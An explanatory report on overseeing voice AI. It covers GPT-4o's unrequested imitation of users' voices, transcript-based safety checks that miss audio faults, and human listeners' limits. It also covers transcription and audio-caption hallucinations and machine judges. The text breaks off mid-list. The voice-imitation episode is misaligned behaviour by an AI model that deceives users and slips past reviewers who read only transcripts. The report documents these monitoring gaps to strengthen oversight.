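# Overseeing AI systems whose behavior lies in audio and other signals humans review poorly

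## How people oversee AI behavior they cannot read

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it did and judging whether it should have. Most oversight relies on text. A reviewer can read a chatbot's answers, search thousands of them for a word, and quote a bad sentence to a colleague. But some AI systems act through speech, video or the movement of a robot, and some work on sensor readings that mean nothing to a person looking at them. Researchers call each kind of signal a modality. People review most of these signals more slowly than text, and some not at all, so overseers read transcripts, scores and captions produced by other software. It is hard to know how far to trust these outputs or how to check them.

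### The GPT-4o voice imitations

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a speech-to-speech model. A single neural network takes in sound and answers in sound, without working only through text, and replies in about a third of a second on average. OpenAI intended it to speak only in a few preset voices made with voice actors. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, discloses that in rare cases during testing, GPT-4o answered in an unrequested imitation of the user's voice. The technology news site The Decoder describes an example in which the model shouted "No!" and then continued its sentence in a voice like the user's.

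A transcript of such an exchange would contain an exclamation and some ordinary words, and nothing in it would look wrong. It could even mislead reviewers, since software that sorts speakers by voice might attribute the model's words to the user.

Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers, whom OpenAI recruited to provoke failures, spoke to successive versions of the model in 45 languages. Impersonation was one of the subjects they covered. After the discovery, OpenAI added two defenses. It trained the model on examples in which the correct answer was always in the chosen preset voice. It also built a separate classifier that compares the model's voice with the preset voice as it talks and cuts off the output if they differ.

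In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" departure from the preset voice. The test clips included other preset voices, various human voices, and recordings in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt. False alarms made up 4% of the classifier's alarms in English and 5% in other languages, and each one ends a conversation in which nothing was wrong. The perfect detection rate warrants some caution because OpenAI chose the clips and decided which departures were meaningful. Still, the classifier is a good safeguard of its kind because it checks the sound itself, where the fault occurs.

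Most of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4o's speech checked text rather than the audio itself. OpenAI scored only the text of the model's spoken answers, except where a test plainly concerned the audio, as with voice cloning. Its moderation software ran on transcripts of what the user and the model had said. The company restricted erotic and violent speech partly because such material may be more evocative aloud than on the page, yet the filter it describes for this purpose checks a transcript of the user's request. Judged by the words alone, the results were reassuring, with the model avoiding unsafe answers in a standard set of safety tests 93% of the time in audio and 95% in text.

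According to the card, this method misses background noises, sound effects or a wrong voice in the model's output, because they leave no trace in the text. OpenAI also made most of its spoken test questions by running written ones through speech synthesis, so they did not cover the range of intonation, noise and overlapping speech found in real use. Testers saw anecdotal evidence that poor audio, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safe behavior, a kind of failure that clean synthetic questions would tend to miss.

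### Voice models in 2026

Voice has since become an ordinary way to use AI. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced its older voice mode with GPT-Live-1, a "full-duplex" model that can listen and speak at the same time, with a smaller version for free users. 吕's article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐* (2026), covers rival products from Google and ByteDance and reports that more than 150 million people have used ChatGPT through voice or dictation. In September OpenAI announced access for outside developers, with support for telephone lines, in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, followed in November for use in websites, apps and customer service, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), from Taiwan's 自由時報. OpenAI also introduced a product that translates live speech from more than 70 languages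 into 13, described in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), and few reviewers could follow both sides of many of those conversations.

In older voice assistants, one program turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program read the reply out. As 吕 notes, the first step lost tone, emotion and background sound, and the assistant could not laugh or sing. But this design made oversight easier, because people could read exactly what the language model had received and written. With a speech-to-speech model, a transcript is another program's reconstruction of the audio.

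OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of "voice-native evaluations". One starts from real recordings that users agreed to share. For the other, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its own safety policies, converted them to speech and played them to the model. Scores run up to 1, and higher scores indicate safer behavior.

| Category | Real prompts: old voice mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: old voice mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
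| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | n/a | n/a | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | n/a | n/a | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI stresses that these are not failure rates in everyday use, because it deliberately chose hard cases. It built the real-prompt set around cases that the old voice mode had handled badly. This somewhat favors the new model, because a model that failed just as often, but on different cases, would still look like an improvement. The drop on emotional reliance, from 0.88 to 0.82, is not statistically significant. Still, GPT-Live-1's two lowest scores in both sets are for mental health and emotional reliance, where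 much probably depends on how the user and the model sound. The card offers no explanation for these scores.

It is also hard to tell how much of this testing involved sound. OpenAI says it first transcribed the real recordings, then generated the model's responses and evaluated them for safety. This description leaves unclear whether the model answered the recordings or only the transcripts, and whether the evaluation covered the spoken replies or only their words.

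As for voice imitation, red teamers tried impersonation and cloning on GPT-Live with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, and OpenAI reports that the model was "policy-compliant by default". It gives no number of attempts and no rate. Nor is it clear whether the finding covers unprompted imitation, which was the fault in 2024, or only requests to imitate somebody. A reader who sets the two cards side by side therefore cannot work out whether the old problem has become rarer. (GPT-Live-1.1 has a system card of its own, which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists.)

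### From signal to verdict

Overseeing behavior in this way always involves the same chain of steps. For example, a bank might use a voice model to answer its phones, and a manager might want to know whether the model pressures customers into buying insurance.

The chain begins with the signal, here the recorded call. Software then turns the signal into a machine-made summary, which is any account of it that a person can read, such as a transcript, caption, score, label or report. In the bank's case, one program might write the transcript. An audio-language model, which takes in audio and text together and answers in text, might add that the agent sounded "calm and friendly" and give the call nine points out of ten. A model that scores another system's output in place of a human reviewer is called a machine judge. The human reader, here the manager, then forms an impression of the call from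 these materials. The next step should be a check that tests this impression against something other than the summary. The chain ends with a verdict on whether the agent pressures customers.

Each step can go wrong. Transcription software drops words and sometimes invents them. Even a perfect transcript omits paralinguistic cues, which are everything a voice conveys apart from the words, such as tone, emphasis, hesitation and emotion. "You can of course decline" can be an assurance or a threat, depending on the tone. A machine judge that labels the tone may have used the recording or guessed from the wording, and the label doesn't show which. The manager may assume a call was friendly because the transcript is. Of all the steps, organizations are most tempted to skip the check, because the chain produces a verdict without it.

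Checks differ in what they can establish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that supported audio from the model has carried a watermark, a pattern that software can detect, since July 31, 2026. The watermark is a good way to check where a clip came from, but it can't show whether the voice in the clip was bullying someone. The GPT-4o voice classifier likewise checks only one property of the sound.

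The best checks compare a human or machine reviewer's verdicts with ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of that reviewer. OpenAI had ground truth for its voice classifier because it knew which voice was in each test clip. The bank has no comparable ground truth for "pressure".

### Why some signals resist review

Audio takes longer to review than text because a reader can skim a page, but a listener hears a recording in order and at roughly the speed it happened. Audio is also hard to search. A program can find every use of the word "guarantee" in a year of transcripts, but it can find every sarcastic use only if a person or another program has already reviewed the audio.

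Audio can also be ambiguous. A two-second silence on a call may be hesitation, tact or a slow network, and two careful listeners can disagree about it with no text to settle the matter. It is even harder to judge whether a voice has drifted between the second minute and the ninth, because a listener has to remember the earlier sound or keep replaying it, while a reader can put two passages side by side. A reviewer would recognize the GPT-4o imitations only after hearing the user's voice as well as the model's.

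People cannot directly perceive some signals, such as ultrasound, the raw output of a radar unit, or the stream of joint angles from a robot arm. Reviewers need an instrument or a program to examine these signals, and more review time would not help.

Time is the measurable obstacle to reviewing ordinary speech. If the bank's model handles 10,000 calls of ten minutes each, the recordings last about 1,667 hours. One person listening 40 hours a week, without taking breaks or replaying anything, would need nearly 42 weeks to hear them all. Playing them at double speed would halve that time, but the listener would miss some of the same cues that the transcript lacks.

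Reviewers usually listen to a sample of calls, which works well for common faults. If one call in five contains undue pressure, a few dozen recordings will reveal it. But a sample can easily miss rare faults. If 10 of the 10,000 calls contain something serious, a random sample of 100 takes about 17 hours to hear and has slightly less than a one in ten chance of including any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the bank would have to sample about 2,600 calls, which would take some 430 hours to hear. The calculation also assumes that listeners will recognize the fault when they hear it.

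So the bank falls back on machine-made summaries. The central problem with this kind of oversight is that the people who need the summaries mostly can't check them against the recordings. They have to trust the summaries on other grounds, such as the software's record on similar material or its agreement with a second program that works differently.

Some of the software's reports are easier to check than others. If it reports that the agent raised its voice at 4 minutes 12 seconds, the manager can check by playing ten seconds of the call. A report that the agent never raised its voice takes much longer to check, because the manager has to listen to the whole recording, and most summaries of most calls will in effect report that nothing went wrong. A manager who spot-checks only the alarms will learn how many are false, but not what the software missed.

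To check how AI software handles audio, someone has to run it on recordings with known answers. A developer can create these answers when the question is whose voice is speaking, but whether a voice sounds threatening, insincere or distressed is usually decided by a panel of human listeners, so the "known" answer is limited by what they can hear.

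## What human listeners miss

People often judge audio-reviewing software against human listeners' answers, so the listeners' accuracy matters. Researchers can test it by asking listeners whether two recordings come from the same person, or whether a voice is real or synthetic. Both skills matter for overseeing voice models, and ordinary listeners make many mistakes on both tasks.

### Same speaker or different speakers

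In the first part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022) asked whether a judge listening to two recordings would identify speakers better than forensic software. This matters legally because common-law courts should admit expert testimony only if it helps the judge or jury decide something they could not decide as well alone.

The team copied the recording conditions of a real case. In each pair, one recording sounded like a compressed landline call with people talking in the background, and the other like an interview in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. All the speakers were men with Australian accents. The two recordings came from the same speaker in 31 pairs and from different speakers in 30. Each recording lasted about 15 seconds, and listeners could replay them. The analysis covered 169 listeners with university degrees: 53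 Australian-English, 61 North American and 55 Spanish-speaking. The software reduces each voice to a list of numbers and compares the lists. The team had calibrated it on recordings made under the same conditions.

Listeners and software both answered with a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. A ratio of 20 means that the properties of the two voices are 20 times more probable if one man made both recordings than if two men did. A ratio of 1/20 is equally strong evidence that two men made them, and a ratio of 1 favors neither hypothesis. The ratio is not the probability that the speakers are the same, which also depends on the other evidence. If the odds that the suspect made the call were 1 to 100 before anyone listened, a ratio of 20 raises them to 1 to 5, so the caller is still probably somebody else.

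To score these answers, the team used the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda_{s_i}}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+\Lambda_{d_j}\right)\right)$$

Here Λ is the likelihood ratio given for a pair, N is the number of pairs, and *s* and *d* mark same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. The penalty for each answer is small if the ratio strongly favors the correct conclusion and large if it strongly favors the wrong one. Cllr averages the penalties within each type of pair, then averages the two results. Lower scores are better, and someone who always gives a ratio of 1 scores 1.

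Suppose a listener hears two same-speaker pairs and two different-speaker pairs and gets three of the four right, favoring the truth by a factor of 4 each time. The penalty for each of these answers is log₂(1.25), or 0.32. On the remaining same-speaker pair, the listener wrongly favors "different speakers" by a factor of 2, for a penalty of log₂(3), or 1.58. The Cllr is 0.64, so the answers are of some use. If the listener had favored "different speakers" by a factor of 100, the penalty for that answer would have been 6.66 and the Cllr would have been 1.91, much worse than saying nothing, even though three of the four answers would still have been right.

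The software scored 0.42, where lower is better, and none of the 169 listeners matched it. The best listener scored 0.51, and 104 listeners scored 1 or worse. The software also put 87% of the pairs on the correct side of 1, a higher share than any listener managed. Familiarity with the language helped, as Australians did best and Spanish speakers worst. Most Australians had overestimated how many pairs they would get right, and listeners' estimates in general predicted their accuracy poorly.

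Cllr is a harsh test for people who have never assigned a likelihood ratio. Some listeners typed the same number, such as 100, for almost every pair, and some may not have tried hard. A reviewer of the paper proposed correcting listeners' answers statistically before scoring them, but Basu and colleagues replied that nobody does this for judges. That reply is fair for courts, but an organization that employs regular reviewers could measure and correct their habits. Geoffrey Morrison, one of the researchers, directs a company that sells forensic voice comparisons.

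Another 57 North Americans listened to each pair and saw the software's likelihood ratio before giving their own. They did much better than people who only listened, but their adjustments mostly made the software's answers worse. None achieved a better Cllr than the software alone, and only one classified more pairs correctly (89%). However, this software had been tested on nearly 90,000 other pairs recorded under the same conditions. A manager has much less reason to defer to a machine judge that nobody has tested this way.

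### The bias toward "different speakers"

More than 90% of the listeners leaned toward "different speakers" compared with the software. In the second part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Basu, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested whether this was because a phone line and an echoing room make one man sound like two. They warned one set of listeners about the effect and gave others clean recordings of the same speech. Neither change reduced the bias, and clean audio may even have increased it.

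Clean audio improved accuracy. The best Australian listener made two errors in 58 pairs, the best North Americans made seven, and the software made one. Basu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people sorted 30 short, clean clips by speaker. The clips came from two people, but listeners typically sorted them into 4 to 14 groups, depending on which two voices they heard.

This bias leads reviewers to miss imitations when they check whether a model has copied a user's voice. It might weaken or reverse in practice, because these listeners knew nothing about the case and had no transcript. Reviewers who have that context may form expectations, which can change what they hear.

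### Groups and voting

Adding reviewers is a natural remedy for individual error. For the third part of *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) assembled mock juries over video calls. Members first answered privately, then discussed the recordings until they reached an answer everyone could accept. The rules barred simple averaging and majority votes. The team analyzed 23 groups, which judged six same-speaker and six different-speaker pairs. The team had wanted 12 people in every group, but only one group had that many, and some had as few as five.

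| Test | Software's Cllr | Best human Cllr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy recordings, listening alone | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Noisy recordings, software's answer shown | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Clean recordings, listening alone | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Noisy recordings, group discussion | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The software's score is worse in the last row because the 12 pairs included unusually many that it was known to handle badly. Even so, it beat 18 of the 23 groups on Cllr. Error rates were much closer. Thirteen groups made more errors than the software if an answer of 1 counts as an error, and ten did if such answers are left out. Many groups therefore leaned the right way but put too little weight on their conclusion. Bali and colleagues consider Cllr more meaningful because a court needs to know how strong the evidence is. For a reviewer who only has to decide which calls to check more closely, the error rate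 may matter just as much.

The groups also did better than a "wisdom of the crowd" answer, calculated as the geometric mean of the members' private ratios. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that seeing other people's estimates makes a crowd less accurate and more confident. In that work, though, people saw one another's numbers without discussing them. Averaging also loses information when people disagree. If one listener favors "same" by a factor of 10 and another favors "different" by a factor of 10, the geometric mean is 1, which favors neither answer. In a discussion, one of them can replay the recording and perhaps persuade the other. But neither discussion nor averaging removed the bias toward "different speakers".

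The paper cites a striking fingerprint result on when pooling works. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020), in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, gave 36 professional examiners and 36 novices the same 48 pairs of prints. Half the pairs matched, and the others were close lookalikes from a police database of some 67 million prints. The researchers then calculated what a majority vote among three people would have decided. These are the results for pairs that people could study without a time limit:

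| | One expert | Three experts | One novice | Three novices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches missed | 15% | 4% | 24% | 21% |
| False matches | 2.8% | 0% | 60% | 71% |

(The original paper gave the last figure as 79%, which Tangen, Kent and Searston (2023) corrected.) The fall to 0% involves few errors. Each examiner judged only two non-matching pairs without a time limit, so 2.8% is two mistakes in 72 judgments. The pattern was similar with a 20-second limit. Experts improved until the group reached about nine people, while novices still declared false matches about half the time in groups of 35.

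If three reviewers each err with probability *p*, independently of one another, their majority vote errs with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. An individual error rate of 15% falls to about 6%, but one of 60% rises to about 65%. Voting therefore helps only on the kinds of cases that the typical reviewer gets right more often than wrong. The reviewers must also make different mistakes, because if they all share a blind spot, adding more of them helps very little.

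Taking a majority vote among listeners works poorly for faults that are hard to hear. Suppose each listener notices 40% of the bad calls and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. A majority of three independent listeners would catch only 35% of the bad calls, fewer than a single listener would. Acting on any single flag would catch 78%, but would also wrongly flag 14% of the good ones. That may be worthwhile if someone can check the flagged calls properly. Neither rule helps with a fault that nobody can hear, and recordings can contain content that a model responds to but a listener does not notice.

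### Real and cloned voices

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran the largest listening experiment so far on synthetic speech. In an online game, players could replay each clip as often as they liked before calling it real or fake, and then saw the correct answer. About half the clips were real, and the fakes came from 138 systems. The researchers analyzed 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people and compared them with those from a similar game in 2021.

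Players recognized 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in 2021, but they correctly accepted only 64.1% of the real clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of all recorded speech. This seems plausible, but the players were different, and at least two of the three collections of real speech date from after the 2021 game, so harder clips may explain some of the drop. Detection of fakes also varied by system. Players caught about three quarters of the fakes from some older designs but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, the kind people are most likely to hear.

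The researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time. But such detectors often do badly on synthesis systems missing from their training data, and this one's accuracy fell to about 84% on two families of systems.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and its source for the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners identified AI voices as AI only about 60% of the time.

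*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners heard two recordings and decided whether they came from the same person. They answered "same" for 69% of pairs of real recordings from one speaker, 59% of pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of that speaker, and 26% of pairs of real recordings from different speakers of the same gender and a similar age and accent. Listeners therefore accepted a clone only slightly less often than the speaker's own voice. The 59% is lower than the figure in Barrington and colleagues' experiment, which may be because the clones or recordings differed. Still, a reviewer who relied on a single listener would often miss an imitation.

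How well listeners detect fake speech varies widely with the material. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. But in one, participants detected a clone of a familiar professor's voice only 37% of the time, and in another, listeners caught just 16% of recordings that mixed real and fake speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls did worse than chance. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, all of which current systems can imitate. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones sound realistic but not more human than real voices, whereas some AI-generated faces look more human than real ones.

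The best recent result for human reviewers comes from *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an in-person experiment in which 31 hearing participants judged audiovisual clips correctly 88.0% of the time. Seeing the speaker may have helped them, since they could compare the face with the sound, which a reviewer of phone calls cannot do.

### Do trained listeners do better?

Most of these experiments tested ordinary people, but an organization might use trained reviewers. The fingerprint examiners show how much expertise can help, and there is some evidence that it helps with voices too. Basu and colleagues note that forensic practitioners who combined listening with acoustic measurements equaled or beat automatic systems in evaluations in 2010 and 2012. But the software was weaker then, and most participants in the 2010 round judged only 15 pairs.

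Brief training improves people's detection of synthetic speech only slightly. The Decoder describes an experiment in which familiarizing listeners with fakes raised accuracy by 3.84 percent on average. In another experiment, described in Neuroscience News' *Deepfake Detection*, 30 people barely improved after brief training, although their brain responses to human and AI speech became more distinct. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also reports modest gains from teaching people specific cues. In Müller and Choong's game, accuracy rose from 67% in a player's first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds, then leveled off at around 20 rounds. Players who rated themselves experts in IT scored about four points above the rest.

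The most direct test of professionals, *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026), included only two people, out of the three who routinely compare voices for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. Each recording had four sentences, of which none, one or all were synthetic. When every sentence was fake, the examiners caught 94% of the English sentences made with YourTTS, an older open-source system, but only 65% of those made with a 2024 version of the commercial service ElevenLabs. In Czech, their working language, the figures were 84% and 63%.

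The researchers compared the examiners' English results with those of 82 ordinary listeners, using F1, a score that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On full ElevenLabs fakes, the examiners scored 0.79 and the ordinary listeners 0.48. The examiners were only slightly ahead on full YourTTS fakes. When just one sentence was fake, they were slightly ahead on ElevenLabs but well behind on YourTTS, at 0.68 against 0.90.

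The two examiners also made opposite mistakes. In Czech, one accepted all 16 genuine sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences from the full ElevenLabs fakes. The other caught all 16 fake sentences but accepted only 5 of the genuine ones. Neither was highly certain of any wrong answer. An organization that hired only one of them would have got a reviewer who either missed most modern clones or rejected most real speech, and it could not have known which without testing that examiner on recordings with known answers.

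One examiner then analyzed the Czech recordings with the usual forensic tools, knowing that some might be synthetic. The tools gave the four genuine recordings likelihood ratios between 3.1 and 388 in favor of "same speaker". Two of the four full ElevenLabs fakes received ratios within that range, 14.9 and 32.7. The examiner did not flag either of them as possibly synthetic, nor three of the four recordings with a single ElevenLabs sentence. Malinka and colleagues explain that the ratio compares only two hypotheses, that the known speaker produced the recording or that someone else did. A good clone scores highly because it resembles the known speaker, and the ratio does not test whether a human spoke.

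## What transcripts and summaries leave out or invent

In the bank example, a call may go through the four steps below before the manager reads anything about it. A program that works only from the transcript can guess at what the transcript lacks but can't recover it.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that later steps can't undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | Sound | Words with approximate times | Lost tone, pauses and background sound; wrong words that still make sense; invented sentences |
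| Speaker labelling | Sound and word times | A speaker for each line | A promise or refusal under the wrong person's name |
| Emotion labelling | A few seconds of sound | One label from a fixed list, such as "neutral" | A feeling that isn't on the list, or that changed during the clip |
| Summarizing | Transcript and labels | A few sentences | Dropped details, such as two refusals before a final "yes" |

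Transcripts and summaries can fail in three ways. They can omit something that was in the recording, such as a sarcastic tone or a second voice in the background. They can replace a correct word with a wrong one. They can also invent text for speech that never occurred, which researchers usually call hallucination. Readers can often spot a substituted word because the sentence looks odd. Omissions and inventions are harder to spot, because omissions leave no trace and invented text tends to be fluent.

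### Omission and substitution

Some omissions are deliberate. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on recorded interviews with people with aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, and with a control group. In the transcripts, collected in October 2023, most services by default deleted unfinished words and fillers such as "um". Some also deleted repeated words. All six people with aphasia who gave a preference chose the most heavily cleaned version, because it came closest to what they had meant to say.

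That default makes sense for dictating an email, but it is bad for the bank. If a customer says "um, I, I don't, well, I suppose so", a cleaned transcript may contain little more than "I suppose so".

The standard measure of accuracy, word error rate, hides much of this:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the agent says "This cover is not compulsory." If the software writes "now" for "not", it reverses the meaning, and the error rate is one word in five, or 20%. Writing "The cover" for "This cover" gives the same error rate but barely changes the meaning. Testers usually clean both texts before counting, so a missing "um" doesn't count as an error. Neither does a lost tone of voice, because the correct transcript never contained it.

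In the audit by Mei and colleagues, changing the cleaning method reversed the ranking of two services on speakers with aphasia. Overall error rates ranged from 6% to 9% for the control group and from 12% to 17% for people with aphasia. The error rate averaged 21% for people whose aphasia made it hard to produce words at all. A bank that knows only its software's average accuracy therefore doesn't know how well the software works for the customers an agent could most easily pressure.

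### Invention in speech recognition

The best-known early evidence of invented text in transcripts comes from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips from interviews with people with and without aphasia through Whisper in April and May 2023. They transcribed each clip twice because they expected invented text to change between runs, then checked the suspicious cases by hand. In one clip, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". One run added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added one about egg wash.

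The team confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 clips, or 1.4%. Of these transcripts, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or relationship, or a link to a website. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the control group, and it was more common in clips with long pauses. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

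The 1.4% rate is for clips that averaged ten seconds, and a ten-minute call contains 60 stretches of that length. If inventions occurred independently in each stretch, 57% of such calls would contain at least one (1 − 0.986⁶⁰). Inventions probably cluster in calls with long silences, which would lower that share.

When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 still produced inventions. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced none on the same clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison favored the rivals because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed. However, Mei and colleagues also found inventions only in Whisper's transcripts, in at least 0.9% of clips.

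Speech recognizers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's Whisper and three NVIDIA recognizers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Human annotators found inventions from all seven, in 21% to 44% of clips. The team chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. Inventions also appeared in otherwise accurate transcripts, with word error rates as low as 6.25%, or one word in 16.

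The invented words are often ordinary. All seven recognizers had thirteen invented words and phrases in common, including "okay", "yeah" and "thank you", and six invented "yes". At the bank, an invented "yes" after "Would you like to add the cover?" is a false record of consent, and nobody reading the transcript would find it strange. Software doesn't reliably catch such errors either. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on one version of Whisper found 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and only 54% of its alarms were correct.

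Recognizers like Whisper generate a transcript one piece at a time, based on both the sound and the text so far. When the sound contains little or no speech, the output depends mostly on patterns learned from training text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper large-v3 produced words for 62% of clips of near-silent room noise and 97% of clips of music. Both figures rise to 100% if a stray full stop counts as output.

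Other measurements of the same version differ widely. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report that it invented text for 87% of their speechless clips. The figure in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) is 40.3%, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The researchers used different audio and probably different settings. Some newer recognizers do better but still fail often. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR produced text for 25% to 29% of files containing only noise.

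Measured failure rates can depend heavily on the choice of test recordings. Zolkepli searched transcripts of 8,000 clips from each of several collections for endless repetitions and for words where a separate program detected no speech. The failure rate was 54.7% for noisy YouTube clips, 0.39% for conference calls and 0.01% for clean read speech. The conference calls are closest to the bank's recordings, but hold music and long silences could raise the bank's failure rate.

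A recognizer trained to write nothing when no one is speaking may also drop real speech. One Malay adaptation of Whisper, trained partly on audio without speech, wrote words on only 17% of the room-noise clips, but it recovered only 41% of the short phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by also training on synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so that the model had examples of when to write them. The best version wrote words on 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 48% of real recordings without voices. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting such inventions by more than 80% without any loss of accuracy on speech. An organization buying a "low-hallucination" recognizer should ask how much real speech it drops.

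### Invention in descriptions of sound

An audio-language model can describe what a transcript leaves out, such as a slammed door or an angry voice, but its descriptions can also include things that aren't in the recording. Huang, Zaman and Unoki (2026), in *Noise-Aware In-Context Learning for Hallucination Mitigation in ALLMs*, had 13 models caption 1,000 recordings of everyday sounds. The share of captions containing something the audio didn't support ranged from 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41% for the older SALMONN. The most common error was naming the wrong source for a real sound, but 7% to 22% of captions included an event that never happened. The team had removed recordings that people described inconsistently, so ambiguous real-world audio might produce more errors.

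Misleading questions make models more likely to invent details. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models questions such as how many cat meows a recording contained when it contained only a doorbell. Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, made unsupported claims in 36.5% of its answers overall. For questions about the content of a recording, the rate was 9.5% for speech, 62.6% for other sounds and 73.6% for music. The model was therefore least reliable on the sounds that a transcript omits, which are the ones a manager would most need help with. A manager who asks "How aggressive does the agent sound?" may also get a more damning answer than one who asks for a description.

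Even a neutral question can lead a model to invent a quotation. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), a clip contained no intelligible speech, but when asked what the speaker said, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie."

Captioning models can also invent less by leaving more out. In *AudioCapBench* (2026), the OpenAI model that invented least also gave the least accurate and complete descriptions, because it wrote short, generic ones. Better models may make errors that are harder to notice. *AVSCap* (2026) found that weaker video captioners often left out background sounds, while stronger ones more often included them but got the details wrong.

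### Text against audio in LALM-as-a-Judge

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of reviewing by transcript and by sound. Ivry and Watanabe started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations of three to ten turns. For each turn, GPT-4o wrote 40 unsafe replacements, covering eight categories (hate, harassment, dangerous activities, deception, violence, sexual content, self-harm and a general one) at five levels of severity. Speech synthesis then produced each new turn in the original speaker's voice. This gave 24,000 unsafe conversations, each differing from a safe one in a single turn.

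Five people checked a sample of 100 unsafe and 60 safe conversations, using both the audio and the text. On average, they flagged 97% of the unsafe conversations and 15% of the safe ones. They caught 90% of the mildest cases and all of those at the top three severity levels. The raters knew they were looking for unsafe content, which may partly explain the high rate of false alarms.

Each machine judge gave every conversation a safety score from 0 to 1. Ivry and Watanabe call their two main measures "sensitivity" and "specificity", but they don't use these words in the usual sense of the shares of bad and harmless cases that a reviewer gets right. If *s*₀ is the average score for safe conversations and *s*ᵢ the average at severity *i*, their first measure is the smallest drop at any level:

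$$\min_{i=1,\dots,5}(s_0 - s_i)$$

The second measure is the share of the ten pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order. If safe conversations average 0.80 and the five levels average 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40, the smallest drop from the safe average is 0.10, and the judge orders nine of the ten pairs correctly.

With perfect transcripts, LLaMA 3.1, a text-only model, was the best judge on both measures. Its smallest drop was 0.457, and it ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. The three audio-language models in the main comparison had smallest drops of at most 0.28 with perfect transcripts, whether they received text, sound or both.

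Adding audio had mixed effects:

- It helped Qwen2-Audio rank severity, raising its share of correct pairs from 67% to 80%, but barely changed its smallest drop.
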